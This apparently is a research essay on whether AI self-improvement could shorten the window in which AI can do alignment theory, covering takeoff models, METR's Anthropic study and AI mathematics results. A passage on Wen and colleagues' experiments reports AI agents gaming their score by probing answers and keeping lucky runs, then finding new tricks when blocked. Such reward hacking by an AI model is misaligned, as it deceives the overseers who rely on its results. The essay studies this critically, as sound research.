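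So with current kinds of AI, none of these sources alone seems able to take a system from human level to superintelligence in weeks. A large workforce could do so only if it quickly found ways to build much better models.

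## Whether AI can speed up its own software enough to cause a jump

A large AI workforce could look for better algorithms, training data and ways of running models. Each improvement would let the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, who could then look for the next improvement. If this feedback is strong enough, progress accelerates without new hardware, producing a software intelligence explosion. If it is weak, the researchers use up the easy improvements faster than their numbers grow, and progress slows.

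### The break-even point

The strength of the feedback depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. An improvement doubles software efficiency if it is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips.

If r is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency requires about 1.78 times as much research as the one before (2^(1/1.2)). But the chips are now running twice as many researchers, so the work takes 0.89 times as long. If r is 0.8, each doubling requires 2.38 times as much research, which takes twice as many researchers 1.19 times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, slows if r is below 1, and keeps a steady pace if r is exactly 1.

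A small difference in r can greatly change how long software progress takes. Twenty doublings make the software about a million times as efficient. If the first doubling takes a month, all twenty take about 8 months at r = 1.2 and about 14 years at r = 0.8. The last doubling takes about three days at r = 1.2 and more than two years at r = 0.8.

This illustration assumes that twice as many researchers do research twice as fast. In reality, they would sometimes duplicate each other's work and would have to share chips for experiments. If doubling their number raises the pace by only 23 percent, research speeds up or slows down more gradually. Twenty doublings then take about 15 months at r = 1.2 and a little under three years at r = 0.8. So an r slightly above 1 isn't enough for a jump within weeks. Whether a jump happens also depends on how fast research is going when the feedback begins and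 how much improvement is left to find.

### Davidson and Houlden's estimate

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, tried to quantify all of this. They start from the day when an AI company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. If the company had 1,000 researchers, these AIs would do as much thinking as 900,000 people, which is close to the million workers that the training cluster in the last section could run. They assume that from then on, the company's hardware stays the same and only its software improves.

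The model has four uncertain inputs:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Years of progress, at the recent pace, before software reaches its limits | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings of the pace for each doubling of parallel researchers | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Davidson and Houlden's estimate of the initial speed-up comes mostly from asking people. Five AI researchers guessed that such a workforce would make AI progress 2 to 20 times faster, with an average of 5. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and half to hardware, so a fivefold speed-up from software alone means that software improves ten times as fast. When the same researchers estimated each source of the gain separately, the total came to 28. A simple economic formula gave about 15, the product of a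 factor of 5.5 from faster thinking and 2.8 from greater numbers. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements.

Their estimate of r starts from an Epoch AI study of image recognition, in which efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden then adjusted this figure five times:

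- They doubled it to 2.8, because more efficient training produces more capable models as well as cheaper ones.
- They raised it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training, such as better prompting and tools.
- They lowered it to 3, because the supply of chips for experiments would no longer be growing.
- They lowered it to 1.7, because some past progress came from inventing algorithms for ever larger hardware.
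- They lowered it to 1.2, because they expect improvements to be harder to find by 2030.

The result is close to the break-even point and sensitive to every step. For the first adjustment, small machine-learning experiments suggested multiplying by 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. The final r would be about 1.0 with 1.7 and about 1.5 with 2.5, so the evidence barely settles whether progress would speed up or slow down.

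How far software is from its limits is even less certain. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first AI of this kind takes 10²⁸ operations, while a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴. Matching human learning would therefore make training about 10,000 times as efficient. They guess that efficiency could then rise by another factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰, because people see little data, spend most of their time on things unrelated to AI research, and have brains that evolved under tight physical constraints.

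They ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges:

| Progress, at the recent pace | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2, which could barely keep to a topic, and the first ChatGPT. The AIs in Davidson and Houlden's model already match top human experts at AI research, so they expect a gain of that size to make the AIs far better than people in many fields. If a gain of that size counts as a fast takeoff, their model gives it about a 40 percent chance once AI can do all the research.

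Software efficiency has recently doubled about every three months in their units, so in the middle case an eightfold speed-up cuts the first doubling to about 11 days. The feedback then shortens this only to about 9 days before r falls below 1 and progress begins to slow. Three years of AI progress, or 24 doublings of software, takes seven or eight months. If the pace stayed constant after the initial speed-up, it would take nine. Most of the jump therefore comes from starting with so many fast researchers, and the feedback mainly keeps progress from slowing soon afterwards. Ten years of progress in one year requires both an r that stays high and limits that are very far away.

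### What the model leaves out

Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific numbers. They assume smooth trends, so they underestimate the chances of both a stall and a radically better method. Byrnes expects such a method even without self-improvement. They don't model how the AIs would find improvements. They also assume that more efficient training will keep producing better models at the historical rate, although AIs may have to use a lot of computing power to generate good data.

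The model assumes that, during the year in the table, nobody pauses to understand what the AIs have done, check that it is safe, or assess the legal risk. This assumption matters especially for alignment.

Some forecasters expect faster progress than Davidson and Houlden do, and others expect less. By Davidson and Houlden's rough calculation, their model gives only about a 20 percent chance of an explosion faster than the median scenario in *AI 2027*. Erdil and Barnett, whom they cite as sceptics, doubt that such an explosion would make algorithms more than about ten times as efficient.

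Davidson and Houlden also modeled AI speeding up research gradually over five years instead of all at once. The chance of fitting ten years of progress into one rose from 17 to 32 percent. But they also used a higher r and more distant limits for this version, which begins with less advanced software, so the increase doesn't mean that a gradual start is more dangerous in itself.

### Experiments and training runs

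AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need chips. If a company's AIs do 900 times as much thinking on the same hardware, there is much less hardware to test each idea. Davidson and Houlden's formula lets extra thinking make up for missing experiments without limit, which is doubtful. If a project spends half its time thinking and half waiting for results, for example, even infinitely fast thinking would only double its pace.

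However, better researchers can get more out of each experiment. They can run smaller tests, choose them more carefully, write fewer bugs and stop hopeless runs early. When the *AI 2027* team asked AI researchers how they would manage with a tenth of their computing power, the researchers expected to be only 40 percent slower. From this and a few other assumptions, the team calculated a 21-fold speed-up of software progress. But the researchers were imagining a single tenfold cut. If a workforce 900 times as large shared the same chips, each researcher would have 1/900 of the computing power, which amounts to nearly three tenfold cuts in a row.

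Training also takes time. Many improvements are of no use until a company has trained a new model with them, and if a run takes 100 days, only three successive runs fit into a year. The company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten the runs, but those gains would then not make the model more capable. Cutting a run from 100 days to one week would use up nearly four doublings of efficiency. Davidson and Houlden tested a version with this trade-off and got almost the same results, because in a typical explosion the pace of progress doubles only once for every five doublings of efficiency. The AIs therefore have to use only about one doubling in six to shorten the runs enough to keep up.

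That answer works better over a year than over a few weeks. A company with a 100-day training run in progress can't replace its main model next week, although it can improve the tools and prompts around the old one. However, companies can train several models in overlapping runs. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased Anthropic models finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October 2026. We can't tell from these dates how long each run took, but a new model every month or two is faster than three a year.

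### Whether a million researchers can be useful at once

In Davidson and Houlden's formula, every doubling of the workforce raises the pace of progress by the same percentage. At their median value, progress is 8 times as fast with a thousand times as many researchers, and 64 times as fast with a million times as many. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this pattern can't continue indefinitely.

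Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, gives the example of doubling the productivity of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because someone has to think of an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times.

AI research has similar limits. Some calculations in a training run need the results of earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs in parallel but don't make each run finish sooner. A company can't try everything at once, because just storing every possible version of a model with 10 trillion parameters would take a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe. Researchers also have to come up with different plans, learn from each other's results and combine them.

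Better tools can raise the limit. An accurate simulator of the factory would let engineers test many changes at the same time, and software for coordinating teams of AI agents lets one project use more of them. Trammell concludes that the future of the feedback depends on how quickly such tools improve:

- If they improve as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual analysis with r still holds.
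- If they improve more slowly than that, but faster than the technology itself, there is still an explosion, but it takes longer.
- If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation makes progress faster but doesn't keep accelerating it.

Nobody has measured which of these is closest to the truth. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

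Copies of an AI should be easier to coordinate than people, so Trammell expects a large but limited one-time gain when they take over the research. But the copies may think too much alike. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Training could eventually make AI teams more varied than human teams. Each AI could also become a better researcher, which would help even if adding more AIs didn't.

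These limits are stronger evidence against a takeoff in weeks than against one in a year. If extra copies turned out to be useless and only the 5.5-fold gain from faster thinking remained, three years of AI progress would take about 13 months. To fit it into one month, software would have to improve 72 times as fast as it has recently, which seems unlikely unless a very large workforce were useful or somebody found a much better method.

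### What METR found at Anthropic

These models describe a company that has automated all its research. No company has done that, but Anthropic had automated a good part of its research when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied it in 2026. METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was progressing on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

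The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. It has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause this, and attributes roughly 80 percent of the present acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty.

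If software and hardware each accounted for half of earlier progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume, and hardware progress has not sped up, software progress must have become roughly three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Anthropic may already have part of the speed-up that Davidson and Houlden expected from full automation. If the whole speed-up is eightfold and a factor of three has already happened, full automation would add a factor of less than three. Progress would then be faster before full automation, and the change when it arrives would be less abrupt.

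But the estimate is uncertain. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the general improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. AI's help is also hard to separate from other changes. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in ability followed by a trend two to three times as steep. The first appeared in 2024, during METR's earlier period, so their arrival alone can't explain a further acceleration after October 2025. METR still thinks causes other than AI assistance played a large part in late 2025.

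Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI is speeding up the research, but said the exact speedup was hard to determine.

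In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the best internal model guessed that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's speed isn't the company's speed. In July, METR (2026) used a standard economic formula to calculate that if researchers used to spend half their time on coding and now produce eight times as much code, their total output is only about 2.8 times the old level. The company's progress may rise by even less, because it also depends on experiments and computing power.

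METR found no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This is weak evidence against the hope that a shortage of data or experiments will keep takeoff slow. But METR isn't confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. The finding also covers only those 12 months, and the limits Trammell describes might not appear until the AI workforce is far larger.

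### How much of the research AI leads

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of AI's share of the company's research and development work. By this measure, Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated closely with people on more than 90 percent of the work, but it wasn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

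Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by the middle of 2027 and has plausibly automated nearly all of it by the end of that year. The speed of the change makes this worth taking seriously, but companies naturally automate the easiest tasks first, and the index it extends is new. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard method for such measurements and that AI systems help judge the work of AI systems.

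The remaining work may be harder to automate. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic says Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out well-specified experiments but is still much worse at choosing which goals to pursue. METR likewise found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own.

Anthropic also reported that, during one week in July, safety work received about 6 percent of its computing power for AI research and development, and about 12 percent of the part that AI-driven research used. Both shares are far larger than the 100 workers in 100,000 that Cotra fears would work on safety, but Cotra was describing a race between companies with fully automated research, and a share of computing power isn't the same as a share of labour.

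### Whether the window has opened

The window opens when AI can do most alignment research as well as skilled humans, and none of these measurements shows that it can. The METR figure measures progress on well-specified tasks, and the 26 percent figure covers all AI research and development, with people supervising. Alignment theory depends heavily on choosing the right question, the skill at which Anthropic finds Claude weakest.

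The process that will eventually close the window seems to have begun. If AI remains poor at theory, the window could therefore come late and be short. At twice the old pace, ten years of ordinary progress would still take five years. Davidson and Houlden think it possible but unlikely that those ten years will be compressed into one, which would require Anthropic to move five times as fast as it does now.

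The measurements don't show whether that will happen, because they don't measure r. Anthropic's computing power is still growing and people still direct the research, so a doubled pace is compatible with an r of 0.8 or 1.2. Researchers could get better evidence by checking whether software progress keeps accelerating when AI labour increases and hardware does not. They would still have to separate the effect of r from the effect of Trammell's limits on how many AIs can usefully work at once.

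People may also be slow to notice a speed-up. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company's public risk report in August said the pace had "not yet" doubled, while a private version said it was plausible that the pace had already more than doubled. METR calculated a speed-up factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

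On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for doubled progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models. On 9 November, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, but they do not show how much of the acceleration has already happened. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, the company also acknowledged that it had sometimes failed to recognise a major acceleration at first and might do so again.

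About three months passed between "not yet" and the announcement, which at twice the old pace amounts to about six months of ordinary progress. In the faster explosions that Davidson and Houlden simulate, the same delay could amount to years of ordinary progress, and most of the window could pass before the company agreed it had opened.

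## Whether alignment theory can be done in weeks

Even if a company notices immediately that the window has opened and sets a million AI researchers to work on theory, they may not finish before it closes, because much of the work has to be done in sequence.

### Soares's toy model

Soares illustrated this in 2022 with invented numbers. Suppose alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into pieces of five years each, so 180 people could do them all in five years. The other 100 form four chains of 25 years each. Researchers can work on the chains in parallel, but no number of people can finish one in less than 25 years. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time, but a project that brings it two years closer leaves too little, even if that project also completes all 900 person-years of divisible work.

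Soares is thinking of work like Einstein's general relativity, which he doubts anyone could produce without spending years rebuilding the basic concepts. He also thinks that fields often form around slightly wrong ideas, until a new generation learns enough from them to find better ones. If alignment has to repeat that process three times, five years probably won't be enough, no matter how many people join. He considers even 25 years optimistic.

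He has also claimed that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that a team four times as large wouldn't finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, each talented newcomer tends to start a new line of research, which doesn't speed up anyone else's.

Some of Soares's readers doubted the structure of the model as well as its numbers. In the model, success requires a complete theory. But if rougher methods are enough to align AI of about human level, that AI can help to align its successor, and researchers don't have to finish a whole chain of serial work before the first powerful system arrives. They may also be unable to tell which work is serial until they have done some of the parallel work, since a few small experiments can show that a chain won't work. Another reader noted that all of Soares's examples come from theory, whereas engineering can speed up enormously when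 a country puts enough people on it, as in wartime. Someone replied that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows what a solution would involve. That is a good reply for alignment theory, but much of the rest of alignment is already engineering.

The failure to stack may also matter less than it seems. If ten researchers follow ten independent approaches, each with a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 percent. But the successful approach still takes as long as it would have alone.

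### The model at the speed of AI

Soares was writing about people, who all think at roughly the same speed. Faster thinking shortens the chains themselves. At 30 times human speed, the figure Davidson and Houlden assume, a chain that takes people 25 years would take 10 months. AI can also work around the clock, which is over four times the hours in a 40-hour week, so the factor could rise from 30 to about 120.

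| Speed relative to a human researcher | A 5-year piece | A 25-year chain | Research years in a four-week window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 times | 2 months | 10 months | 2.3 |
| 120 times | 15 days | 10 to 11 weeks | 9.2 |
| 326 times | 6 days | 4 weeks | 25 |

At 30 times human speed, even the pieces of work that would take five years at human speed don't fit into four weeks. The number of workers hardly matters, because 184 are enough to do everything in the model at once, and a company could probably run at least 10,000.

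Thinking at 30 times human speed is about 250 tokens a second, and 120 times is about 1,000. But if an AI needs ten times as many tokens as a person to reach the same idea, the real speed-up is a tenth as large. The speed-up could also be much larger if the AI has better ideas or knows more.

AI researchers may work in parallel better than people do, though copies of one model may think too much alike, as Trammell warned. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes a team of nine Claude agents that soon converged on a few kinds of method when they chose their own directions. Agents given different starting directions explored more widely, improved faster and got better final results. So people can decide whether AI researchers spread out or work together, which is hard to do with human theorists.

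AI could also shorten the wait for a new generation of researchers. A company can start fresh copies of a model that have never seen the current theory and let them look at the problem without its assumptions. But those copies learned from the same human writing as the old ones, so they may repeat the same mistake.

### What AI did to old mathematical problems

Mathematics provides the best evidence so far that AI can do years of theoretical work in weeks. The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, limits how long waves can stay sharply focused. Quanta Magazine's *A Tower of Conjectures That Rests Upon a Needle* (2023) placed it at the top of a tower of four conjectures, each of which implies the one below. Shaoming Guo, a mathematician at the University of Wisconsin, told the magazine that nearly half the researchers Guo knew in the field had worked on these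 or related problems. By 2025 mathematicians had proved local smoothing in two dimensions and Kakeya, the lowest conjecture in the tower, in three. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026), OpenAI's AI produced a proof of local smoothing in every dimension on 18 October 2026. By the next day the proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude in about six weeks. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge pointed the search in certain directions, while Claude proposed and developed the arguments and took on more of the work over time. The proof, about 17 million lines of Lean, was published on 20 November, and specialists confirmed it the next day.

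An internal Anthropic model found much of a computer science result without any direction. The result concerns two problems: 3SUM, which is deciding whether three numbers in a list add up to zero, and all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), which is finding the shortest route between every two points in a network. For decades the best methods took time roughly proportional to n² for 3SUM and n³ for APSP, where n is the size of the input, and a branch of theory assumed that nobody could reduce those exponents. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) reduced them to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Someone at Anthropic had asked the model to check and improve some cryptographic constructions, and it came up with the paper's central algorithm instead, in a session that used 16 million output tokens and no human input.

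A person thinking at a little over 8 tokens a second would get through 16 million tokens in about 530 hours, or 13 working weeks. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches without success. So a problem can stay open for decades without needing decades of consecutive thought. This counts against Soares's habit of estimating serial time from the history of science, because much of that time may have been spent waiting for someone to combine the right ideas.

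But the AI also relied on a lot of earlier work. Its algorithm modifies a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which uses an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. The step from there to 3SUM and shortest paths relies on reductions, proofs that a fast method for one problem would give a fast method for another. Researchers had spent years building these reductions, mostly to show that problems were hard. The model supplied a missing step in this existing work, and alignment theory has far fewer finished results to build on.

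Other AI results also build on known ideas. Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* discusses an AI proof of a problem that Yuen left open in 2016. The proof starts where Yuen's paper stopped and adds tricks that specialists in neighbouring fields probably know collectively. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* describes a disproof that used constructions from number theory in geometry. Reusing known ideas is still very valuable, and it may be much of what alignment theory needs. Yuen also reports trying GPT-5.5 on the problem a month earlier and making little progress, so limits on what AI can do may disappear within a month.

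The successes are also weak evidence of how long AI would take on a problem chosen in advance. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) counts hundreds of long-standing problems that AI has helped to solve since September, but not the failed attempts. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, a mathematical advisory panel that OpenAI created wants companies to publish information on how they select their tasks. A company that wants impressive theorems can move on when a problem proves too hard, but it couldn't do that with a particular piece of alignment theory it needed within four weeks.

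### When the hard part is the definition

Lean checked the Riemann proof, but people still had to confirm that the statement at the end of its 17 million lines was the one Riemann had made. They could do this quickly because the statement is short and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for more than a century. Alignment theory has no such statement to compare a proof with, and finding one is a large part of the work.

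Suppose an AI working on the shutdown problem writes a definition of an agent that never interferes with its off switch, designs an agent, and proves in Lean that the agent fits the definition. The proof could be flawless, and the agent might still build a second machine without an off switch, because the definition covered only the agent's own switch. A person who notices this can add a condition about other machines. Lean can't detect that the condition is missing, because it checks only whether the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions it is given.

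Mathematicians make a similar distinction between proving statements and "theory building", which means finding the concepts that explain why the statements are true. Hindustan Times illustrates it with a calculator, which couldn't subtract three from two before people had the concept of negative numbers. The Riemann proof may contain theory building. Many mathematicians had expected a proof to need new theories. Jonathan Keating of Oxford thinks this one uses "completely different ingredients" from OpenAI's earlier proof of a weaker version, in which researchers found many familiar ideas. But Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, one of the verifiers, says "we just don't know what the proof is", and it could take months or years to find out whether it does contain theory building.

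Fast theorem-proving should help with definitions even if AI is bad at inventing them. Theorists often discover that a definition is wrong by proving something absurd from it, or by proving that nothing can satisfy it. In the shutdown problem, a short calculation ruled out the obvious kinds of agent. If AI can look for such failures in an afternoon, a theorist could discard as many bad definitions in a month as the field used to discard in years. The remaining definitions would be better, but they could pass every test anyone thinks of and still leave out something important.

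### How people could judge the work

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this difficulty in the fifth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a score improved. In "normal science", they ask whether the data fit the hypothesis or whether the mathematics is correct. In "conceptual research", which includes philosophy and forecasting, they mostly have to judge the work by thinking about it, and they have a much worse record of reaching agreement.

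Alignment theory falls into two of Carlsmith's categories. Deriving the consequences of a definition is mathematics, which he counts as normal science, while choosing the definition is conceptual research. The results of 2026 are strong evidence that AI can speed up the derivations, but much weaker evidence that it can speed up the choice of definitions.

Carlsmith is nevertheless fairly hopeful. AI could begin with alignment research that people can check, including research on how to check other work. For example, it could test whether AI assistants help people spot flawed arguments, or whether a model that works honestly on tasks people can check also works honestly on tasks they can't. People could then use the better methods to judge conceptual work. This order is sensible, but it means that the conceptual work has to wait. If the checkable research takes three weeks of a four-week window,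 only one week remains for the conceptual work. Carlsmith lists lack of time among the most serious ways to fail, and says he has no fancy answer to it.

He also expects that AI able to take control from people could do alignment research as well as the best human researchers. Getting it to do so would be hard because companies train AI on examples and expert feedback, and alignment is a young field with little of either.

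Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are less hopeful. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AIs doing alignment research could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment without intending to deceive. Much alignment research consists of "fuzzy" tasks with no clear standard of success, such as deciding what a good score on an imperfect test implies, and they expect errors in this work to be harder for people to spot when AI has done it. They propose testing AI on finished research problems that are too recent for it to have learned the answers. This would be a good test of whether AI can choose definitions, but alignment theory has few finished problems to use.

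*Alignment is not solved*, an essay on the Substack newsletter Aligned, takes the opposite view. It argues that people don't have to align superintelligence themselves if they have an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. They can understand its work because the AI is at their own level. When a task has no natural score, they can write a list of criteria, have the AI optimize for it, and rewrite the list when the AI finds a way to cheat.

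This is convincing for one AI working at human speed. But at 30 times human speed, each AI does more than two years of work in a month, and there may be thousands of them. People could read only a small part of the AIs' work, or rely on other AIs to summarize it. People also need time to rewrite the criteria in each round, so a short window allows only a few rounds.

### AI doing alignment research

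Experiments in 2026 tested AI directly on alignment research, though on problems where results could be scored. Wen and colleagues chose weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of using a weak model to train a stronger one, just as people may one day have to train AI smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would if trained on the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

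These numbers alone aren't enough to conclude that AI could solve a central problem of alignment in a week. When the team tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production-scale Claude model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. The team suspected that they hadn't drawn enough information out of the larger model, and they tried only a simple version of the idea. The agents' methods also tended to exploit peculiarities of the data and models they had worked with.

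Some of the agents cheated. They worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score, and they tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest. On programming problems they ran the code to see whether it worked, which defeated the purpose of learning from a weak teacher. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when the team blocked some of them, the agents found new ones. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from having and testing ideas to designing good measures of success. In alignment theory, the equivalent task is choosing the definition.

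Another of their findings is discouraging for theory. The agents did much worse when Claude wrote a large pool of specific research ideas in advance instead of developing them as results came in. Many ideas that sounded principled didn't work. The agents succeeded partly because they could run an experiment and find out within hours that they were wrong, which theorists often can't do.

Later results were better. In the August experiments by Chen and colleagues, the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea. Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, in an early version that lacked most of its alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours, and the best closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect safety score. Anthropic's full training closed 72 percent in the released version of Opus. This is encouraging for the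 plan to have each generation of AI help align the next, because a weaker model improved a stronger one within days.

The agents mostly refined what people had already published. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their proposals used a single known technique. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that another AI judged sufficiently new, the novelty score of the best method for reducing sycophancy rose from 39 to 64, compared with 36 for the human ideas. But people had still chosen the question and the tests.

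### What else takes time

Alignment theory takes time to test as well as to think through, because someone eventually has to try it on a real AI. If a theory only changes the last stage of training, the test might take days, as it did for Sonnet and Opus. If it requires a different kind of training from the start, a company might need a 100-day run, more than three times as long as a four-week window.

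People also need time to understand the results. Anthropic gave the new algorithm to Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September, and their paper appeared in October. With Claude's help, they simplified the algorithm, made it stronger and found further uses for it. That is fast for such an important result, but two leading experts still needed weeks for one algorithm in their own field. The Riemann proof would take much longer to understand. Alpöge decided not to publish Claude's explanation of it in ordinary mathematical language, which runs to more than a quarter of a million pages. Reading it would take four years at two minutes a page and 40 hours a week.

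Some results are easier to understand. Wen and colleagues found that understanding and checking their agents' ideas took far less time than coming up with them would have. Companies might also be able to train AI to write shorter proofs and clearer explanations. Where a proof checker is enough, they could rely on it instead of human understanding, which would be reasonable for a lemma but reckless for the definition of a safe agent.

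Carlsmith suggests that the AI can continue its research while people check it, and that people can step in when they find a problem. This works well for many separate projects, but badly when each step builds on the one before. If people take a week to find a mistake in an early step, an AI working 30 times as fast as a human will already have built seven months of research on it.

The people in charge also have to agree to act on the theory. Mathematicians can wait for agreement. The Clay Mathematics Institute won't consider paying its million-dollar prize for the Riemann hypothesis until a solution has been published, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. A company with a four-week window would have to decide whether to trust a theory that few people had read.

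### Theory before arrival

AI can help with alignment theory before it can do most alignment research. The models of 2026 can't replace alignment researchers, but they can already prove theorems that the best mathematicians couldn't. Alignment theorists can now work the way Alpöge does, with a person choosing directions and an AI developing the arguments. For example, a theorist with a new definition of corrigibility can ask an AI to look for an agent that satisfies the definition but is still dangerous, then ask for a proof that no such agent exists under stated assumptions, and check the proof in Lean.

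So present AI may speed up some of the work in Soares's chains before the window opens. If it makes a theorist three times as fast, two years of work would complete six years of a 25-year chain. An AI working 120 times as fast as a human could then do the remaining 19 in about eight weeks, instead of the ten or eleven the whole chain would take. Those two years would also give people time to understand the definitions the AI would be building on.

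## Whether a shorter window makes early theory more valuable

A shorter window sometimes makes early theory more valuable, because every year of theory that people finish before arrival is a year of work that AI doesn't have to fit into the window. But if the theory needs far more work than people can do before arrival, losing the window makes early theory nearly worthless.

### When the theory is ready in time

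Suppose alignment theory needs S years of research at the human pace, and people do T of them before arrival. The window lasts W years, and AI works k times as fast as people during it, so AI adds kW years of research. The theory is ready in time if

T + kW ≥ S.

If T = 5, the total is 25 years of work with a window in which AI does 20 years' worth (for example, by working 120 times as fast as people for two months), and five years with no window. An extra year of early theory changes the outcome only if the total would otherwise have fallen short by less than a year. With the window, that means the theory needs between 25 and 26 years of work, and without it, between five and six. So losing the window makes the extra year more valuable only if the theory is more likely to need between five and six years than between 25 and 26.

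Suppose the theory depends on a single idea that could come at any time. Theorists have about a 5 percent chance of finding it each year, however long they have already looked, so the search takes 20 years on average. (The search time is exponentially distributed, with a 1 − e^(−x/20) chance of success within x years.) The extra year raises the chance of success by 1.4 percentage points with the window (from 71.3 to 72.7 percent) and by 3.8 points without it (from 22.1 to 25.9 percent). Losing the window makes success much less likely, but it makes the extra year almost three times as valuable.

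Now suppose the time needed to develop the theory is normally distributed, with a mean of about 25 years and a standard deviation of five. With the window, the extra year raises the chance of success from 50 to 57.9 percent. Without the window, there are only five years of work, which is four standard deviations below the mean, and the extra year raises the chance from about 3 in 100,000 to 7 in 100,000. Losing the window therefore makes the extra year about 2,000 times less valuable.

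In this 25-year case, early theory is worth most when AI can almost finish the theory within the window. If AI could do 30 years of work in that time, the extra year would add only 0.9 points, because the theory would probably be ready anyway. If AI could do only ten years of work, the extra year would add 1.3 points, because the theory would probably be late even with it.

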